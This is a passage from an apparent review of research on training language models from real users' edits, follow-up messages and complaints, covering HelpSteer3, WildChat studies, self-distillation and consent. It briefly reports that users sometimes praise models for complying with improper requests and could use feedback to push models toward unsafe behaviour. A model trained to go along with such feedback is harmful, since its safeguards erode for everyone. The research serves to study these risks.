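This study is the best evidence here from real users' edits, but its training data were artificial. Jeong and colleagues note that most earlier work on clinicians' edits only counts and classifies them. Developers train coding tools on whether real users keep or change code, but no comparable public result shows how much training on real people's edits to prose improves a model.

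### Drafts that nobody edits

People edit a draft only if it is worth saving. Otherwise they write their own or ask the model again, and the log may contain no edit. An unedited draft may therefore have needed no changes, been discarded or never been read.

This can make a worse model look better. In the following invented example, two models each write 1,000 drafts, and users change 40% of the text in the drafts they edit.

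| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 300 | 300 |
| Edited, then sent | 500 | 300 |
| Discarded | 200 | 400 |
| Average cost if discarded drafts count as unedited | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Average cost if discarded drafts count as fully rewritten | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Model B seems to need less editing only because people give up on its drafts twice as often. An email program can avoid this mistake by checking whether the user sent the text. A chatbot often can't, because people copy the draft into another program and edit it there.

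### Paying people to edit

A company that pays for edits can choose which drafts get edited. NVIDIA did this for the dataset described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people commented on each answer from a language model, and someone else then edited the answer to follow the comments. The training set contains 14,461 edited answers. Paid editing still has some of the same gaps as voluntary editing, because the company left out answers that most commenters had called perfectly helpful or not helpful. It excluded the first kind because there was nothing to improve, and the second because they needed rewriting from scratch.

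Payment also changes what people fix. Some paid editors ignored the comments and made their own changes, which shortened answers by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. NVIDIA's researchers examined these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had a reason to overlook problems that would take a lot of work to fix. Users also avoid effort, but they have to use the edited text themselves.

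This is an expensive way to collect feedback. An average answer was about 270 words long and an average comment about 75. If people read 250 words a minute and write 40, three commenters spend about nine minutes in total, and the editor needs another two to read the answer and comments before editing. In those 11 minutes, a labeler could compare five pairs of answers of the same length, which would provide 1.8 bits at 0.36 bits per comparison. A paid edit is worth buying only if it reveals more than that, which it could well do.

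NVIDIA used the data to train one model that comments on answers and another that edits them. The fairest available comparison with preference labels is on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions with automatic scoring. Generating 16 answers and using a reward model to pick the best scored 88.5. Generating eight, improving them with the two new models and using the same reward model to pick the best scored 91.0, with roughly the same amount of computation. The margins of error only just touch, so the gain is probably real. This shows that edits can add to what a reward model provides, but it doesn't show that spending a dollar on edits improves results more than spending it on comparisons.

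The evidence from human judges is weaker. On 44 questions, they preferred the system with comments and edits 16 times and the original model 7 times, and found no real difference in the other 21. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time.

The comments may account for much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues' editing model scored 86.4 on Arena Hard when trained on edits with comments and 84.5 when trained on the same edits without them. Unedited answers scored 85.0. These differences are close to the margin of error, but they fit the medical results in suggesting that developers often need to know why someone made an edit as well as what they changed.

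## Follow-up messages and corrections in chat

NVIDIA paid people to explain what was wrong with an answer, but chatbot users often do this without pay. If a draft is too stiff or a program crashes, complaining is a quick way to get a better one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured such messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Follow-ups in which users tried again and added feedback averaged 272 characters, or about 50 words. Typing that much takes more than a minute, but the users would have done it anyway.

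Researchers broadly agree that follow-up messages and corrections contain information about what users want, but they disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided the feedback in follow-up messages into five kinds. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 conversations contained 101 pieces of feedback.

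| Kind of feedback | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A correction is the most useful kind of follow-up message for training because it describes the answer the user wanted. A message that only says "That's incorrect" reveals little more than a thumbs-down. Complaints and queries outnumber praise by ten to one, but that doesn't mean most answers were bad. Users correct a model to get a better answer, while satisfied users gain nothing by thanking it and can leave without comment.

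Liu and colleagues labeled every follow-up in 109 conversations, using the same five kinds. In the LMSYS chats, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, and the share rose to 96% from the fifth message on. In WildChat, the share was at least 80% throughout. The LMSYS figures are too high to be typical, because they reused the chats in which the earlier study had found feedback. They picked the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34.

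Estimates of how common feedback is also depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found far less feedback.

| Study of WildChat | What counted as feedback | Who labeled it | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any of the five kinds | The researchers | 92% of follow-ups |
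| Jin and colleagues | Praise, or another attempt at the same request | GPT-4o | 45% of follow-ups |
| Shi and colleagues | Any of 18 listed signs | GPT-4 | 13% of chats with follow-ups |

Much of the disagreement is about messages such as "Could you label the y-axis?" Liu and colleagues treat this as feedback because they take it to show that the first plot fell short. But the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the label only after seeing it. In that case the message is a new request, and a developer who trains on it as a complaint penalises a good answer.

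A developer who simply promotes praised answers could weaken a model's refusals. Liu and colleagues scored prompts for toxicity and found that, in both collections, those leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests, and some did so to encourage it to do something harmful. Training against answers that drew complaints doesn't seem to carry the same risk, because refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before other messages.

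### Finding feedback in a million chats

A million chats are too many to read by hand, so developers use a language model to find the feedback in them. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, and checked its results against their own labels. It flagged 134 passages, including 58 of the 101 that the human annotator had marked. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was therefore 43%, and its recall (the share of real feedback it found) was 57%. In the whole collection, it flagged 173,859 examples from 115,312 chats. If its precision was the same there, about 75,000 of those examples were real.

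Some of the apparent errors were debatable, and people don't fully agree on these labels either. When two annotators marked which messages contained feedback, their Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

With a better prompt from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini reached 61% precision but only 36% recall when labeling every message in a chat. A current model should follow the definitions more closely than this older one, but it could do so and still misjudge whether the user was satisfied.

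Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested the harder question with users' own labels. They used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 18% of the messages came immediately after such an answer. The researchers had models rank messages by how likely they were to follow a dissatisfying answer, and scored each ranking by its precision averaged over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score 17.8%.

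| Model | Saw only the user's message | Saw only the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, without examples | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 33.1% | 32.0% |

Follow-up messages carry a real but weak signal. For the small trained model, the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the answer that prompted it. Dissatisfied users often don't show it in their next message.

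Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes helped. The score of one method, which detects unusual messages, rose from 20% to 33% when it was given both. Saito and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then types only "SHORTER". The word alone reveals little, but the sudden change of style suggests annoyance. With so few conversations, the scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers split the data.

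Users also change their minds. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) examined messages that contradict the same user's earlier requests and found that language models often mistook them for normal dialogue. If a user requests a formal letter and then complains that it is too formal, a model trained on the complaint could learn to write informally when asked for a formal letter.

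### Training on what users complained about

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took a model with 7 billion parameters that had never been trained to chat and trained it on 8,448 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78% of the time. When the researchers instead used the same number of randomly chosen answers, GPT-4 still preferred the trained model's answers 75% of the time, so most of the improvement came from learning to chat at all. Training on the praised answers together with ones that users had called wrong, as examples to avoid, raised the rate from 78% to 79%.

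That method uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the feedback would also help. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the original request alone and another after also seeing the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models to imitate 20,000 of the new answers at a time.

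They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are longer and more complex. The table shows the results of training on WildChat.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
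| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the content of complaints gave the best results on short questions and the worst on long ones. It left Vicuna below its starting point on WildBench. Training on LMSYS chats led to the same drop on WildBench for both models, but improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

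Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated preferences may follow such requests less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe, get one with cream, and reply that it should be vegan. Training then pairs the rewritten, vegan recipe with the original request, which never mentioned veganism, so the model learns to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan recipe. Clinicians' edits caused a similar problem by adding facts that the model had no access to.

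### A reply, and a blind spot in AI judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose five categories Liu and colleagues had used, replied in September 2026 that the evaluation was at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

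They used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They also made 2,000 artificial cases by planting errors in good answers to hard questions, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% fixed | 70% fixed |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% fixed | 26% fixed |
| Planted errors, larger model | 96% fixed | 86% fixed |

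The researchers then showed the judge both revisions and asked which was better. For real complaints, it chose the version written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller one. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version in just 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 for the smaller one.

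Part of the explanation is that models changed more of the content when they had feedback and more of the tone and layout when they didn't. The judge seems to have rewarded the changes to tone and layout. When little else differed, it preferred the original answer to one with planted errors at least 96% of the time. It did worst on errors that the larger model had failed to find by itself, which suggests that a model has trouble judging the same kinds of errors it has trouble revising.

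In these results, the test for whether a problem was "fixed" favours feedback by design. The judge that scored the fixes saw the user's complaint and checked whether each revision addressed it, but only one of the two models had seen that complaint before revising. The judge that compared the revisions never saw the complaint. If a user reports that a program crashes on empty rows, a judge who has neither run the program nor read the report may reasonably prefer a version with clearer comments to one that fixes the crash.

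Even so, the user had information about the answer that the judge lacked, and a developer who relies on the judge will discard it. But a fair comparison would show the judge what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with a reward model and LMSYS chats. The model scored the feedback-based answer above the fresh one only 19% of the time without the complaint and 48% of the time with it, a large improvement but still less than half.

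The scores on real complaints are also unreliable. When a person checked 63 of them, agreement with the AI judge had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. If the person and the judge each called 70% of problems fixed, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed in 68% of cases, and 0.81 would mean 92%.

Many of the supposedly decisive cases may therefore not have been decisive. This could explain the 54%, since a judge choosing between two equally good revisions would pick each about half the time. It can't explain the 34%, because unreliable labels pull the result toward an even split, not below it. In those cases the judge preferred the revision without feedback 63% of the time, so it must have favored something about those revisions.

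The planted errors provide the most reliable evidence that feedback helps, because the researchers knew what was wrong. Feedback that explained how to fix the error helped roughly three times as much as a bare "wrong". The explanation raised the larger model's success rate by about 9 percentage points and the smaller one's by about 32, while a bare "wrong" added about 3 and 10 points. Feedback that only named the problem added about 6 and 17 points.

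None of this overturns the earlier training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback on an answer helps a model revise that answer, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps with other people's questions. Feedback can improve the revision without improving answers to other people. The reply does weaken the evidence from WildBench, because an AI judge produced those scores too.

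### Corrections for everyone and wishes of one person

Before running the test on real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that they thought shouldn't change answers for other people. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was a matter of taste or depended on the user's circumstances, like the request for a vegan recipe. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them. The fix rates of 89% and 53% therefore cover only the feedback classified as applying to everyone, about half of the real feedback.

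The other half could do harm if a developer applied it to everyone. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their chats. It classified 36% as preferring concise answers and 50% as preferring long, informative ones. A model that learned from every "make it shorter" would please the first group but give the second shorter answers than they prefer.

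One remedy is to sort the feedback before training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up into separate points and compare each point with the original request:

- **Fix:** every valid answer to the request would have to satisfy this point. Correcting a false fact is an example.
- **Spec:** some valid answers satisfy it and others don't. Asking for an analogy with a kitchen is an example.
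- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. Asking for an unrelated poem is an example.

The fixes train a general version of the model. The optional preferences train a second component, which takes the request and the general model's answer and determines whether the answer needs refinement. A wish for vegan food therefore no longer changes the default pasta recipe. However, the language model being trained sorts the feedback itself, so if it misclassifies a personal wish as a requirement, that wish becomes part of its default behaviour.

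Another remedy is to give the model a description of the user. Jin and colleagues summarised each WildChat user's preferences from their past chats. They had a model rewrite disappointing answers using the user's follow-up message, and trained it to prefer the rewrites when given that user's description. An AI judge simulating the user preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time. The figure was 46.3% when the model had rewritten the answers without the follow-up message, and 32.5% before any training.

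Those gains depended on filtering. Training on all the rewrites improved results on users' own conversations by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when a reward model first removed any rewrite it scored below the original. If reward models share the blind spot of AI judges, this filter may also discard some of the best corrections. In a small human test, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, which shows that the whole procedure works but not how much the users' feedback contributed.

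Shi and colleagues built their WildFeedback dataset in a similar way. GPT-4 found messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, summarised what the user wanted, and wrote an answer to match. This produced 20,281 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In 2024, they noticed that GPT-4 didn't reliably favour the answers written to suit the user when it acted as a judge. When they gave it the user's preferences as a checklist, it favoured those answers more than 70% of the time if GPT-4 had written them, but only about half the time if a smaller model had.

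### Learning from the next message, word by word

The methods above turn a follow-up into a label or a new answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues skip that step. A model can usually infer from a complaint what it should have written, so they train it to write that way without the complaint. This is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this exchange has three steps:

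1. The model calculates how likely it was to write each word (strictly, each token) of its answer, given the request.
2. It repeats the calculation with the user's complaint added to the request, along with an instruction to use the complaint as a guide.
3. Training makes words that have become more likely in hindsight more likely in future, and words that have become less likely rarer.

If $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's next message and $y_i$ the word in position $i$, the signal for that word is

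$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier words of the answer. Here is how this might look for the example, with invented probabilities:

| Part of the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
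| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The model made its mistake at the comma, where it continued instead of stopping. Nearly all the correction falls there, even though no person or reward model had to locate the mistake. The word "YES" was correct and becomes slightly more likely.

Messages unrelated to the answer have little effect, which makes it easier to decide which messages are feedback. After the model had drafted a friendly work email, a request to rewrite it formally produced strongly negative signals on words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the next message was a question about 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero everywhere. This doesn't help with the vegan recipe, because "make it vegan" is clearly related to the answer and would shift the model's probabilities a lot.

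### Why the message has to act as an instruction

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. Under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, equals the user's reward for that answer minus a normalising term. One of these assumptions is that the model follows Bayes' rule when it uses the next message as evidence about which answer came before it.

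That assumption fits complaints badly. Suppose the model gives a wordy answer 80% of the time, and users complain about half of the wordy answers and 1% of the one-word answers. By Bayes' rule, an answer that drew a complaint has a 99.5% chance of being wordy. A model that made this inference would assign a higher probability to its mistake after seeing the complaint, and training would reinforce the mistake. The method avoids this because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance for writing the answer, not as evidence of what the model wrote. Its success depends on how well the model follows that instruction, and the theory provides little support.

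### What 14,000 chats taught

For the main test, the researchers used the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with follow-ups mentioned earlier. ChatGPT wrote the answers, so the data were off-policy for the models being trained. The table shows scores before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3. It also includes a run on 14,000 random WildChat conversations that were not filtered for feedback.

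| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, unfiltered chats | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

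Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, gained up to 1.8 points and did not get worse on any test. With filtered chats, the only clear decline was a 1.2-point drop in maths and coding for the smaller Qwen model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model is good at interpreting follow-ups, which would explain why a small model benefits less evenly. Training on unfiltered chats roughly halved the gains on the first two tests and caused a slight decline in maths and coding.

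These improvements are small, apart from the smaller Qwen model's jump on AlpacaEval. AI judges scored both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so the results may overstate changes in style and miss real corrections. IFEval avoids this problem because a program can check whether an answer meets requirements such as a word count. All four models improved on IFEval, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

The improvement came from knowing how users had reacted to ChatGPT's logged answers, not from copying those answers. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The logged answers were often worse than the model's own.

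The same method can adapt a model to one person, which avoids the question of whether other people share that person's preferences. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Real users are less consistent and may not give feedback as many as 50 times.

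### One score for an answer or one for each word

Most reinforcement learning gives a whole answer a single score. If a 500-word answer contains one wrong word and scores −1, training makes all 500 words less likely. The 499 good words recover only because they also appear in other answers with better scores, so it takes many examples to isolate the wrong one. The same problem arose with Cursor's agents when a user gave one verdict on hours of work.

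Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a single score with word-by-word signals on maths problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempted 282 problems and learned from one of three kinds of feedback. The table shows how often each version was right on 30 new problems, averaged over 12 attempts at each.

| Feedback | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, for the whole answer | 19.7% |
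| Self-distillation from a correct solution | 30.6% |
| Self-distillation from a step-by-step critique | 35.8% |

The critique beat the single score by 16.1 points and the correct solution by 5.3. A larger model wrote the critique, copying the small model's correct steps word for word and rewriting only the faulty ones, so the learning signal was strongly negative at the error and positive elsewhere. With a complete solution, the signal was negative almost everywhere, even when the small model's answer was right, because the solution used different wording and a different approach.

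This suggests that in chat, a short remark about one flaw, such as "the second step is wrong", could teach a model more than a complete rewrite by the user, because the rewrite would also differ from the model's answer in dozens of ways that don't matter.

The evidence for this is indirect because the critic was a capable model that could see the correct solution, and few users are as careful or as well informed. The test also had only 30 problems, so a lead of 5.3 points means fewer than two more problems solved, and Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best result from several points in its training. The 16-point lead over a single score is more convincing, though it still means only about five problems.

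### Consent to train on chats

Follow-up messages can be more revealing than first requests, because people add personal details to explain what the model missed. Someone who asks for a diet plan may mention a kidney disease only after the first plan proves unsuitable. That detail makes the message useful for training, but the user may not want a company to keep it. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that companies that use conversations this way should be transparent, obtain consent and have proper governance.

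Users in the WildChat dataset explicitly agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Ordinary users more often consent through a setting they may never have looked at. In late 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Google had a similar arrangement for its Gemini app. Anthropic had previously left most consumer chats out of training, but in August 2025 it began asking users of its free, Pro and Max plans for permission, with the switch already set to yes. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both excluded business customers' chats by default. Companies revise these terms often, so they may be different in 2026.

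Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can also count as consent to training. OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had opted out of training. A user who means to rate only one answer may therefore be sharing a long conversation.

Consent affects the quality of the data as well as its legitimacy. If lawyers and doctors opt out more often than students, the model learns less about legal and medical work. Asking for consent may also change what people type. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Some would do so to get better answers, but others could push a model toward unsafe behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this risk by itself.
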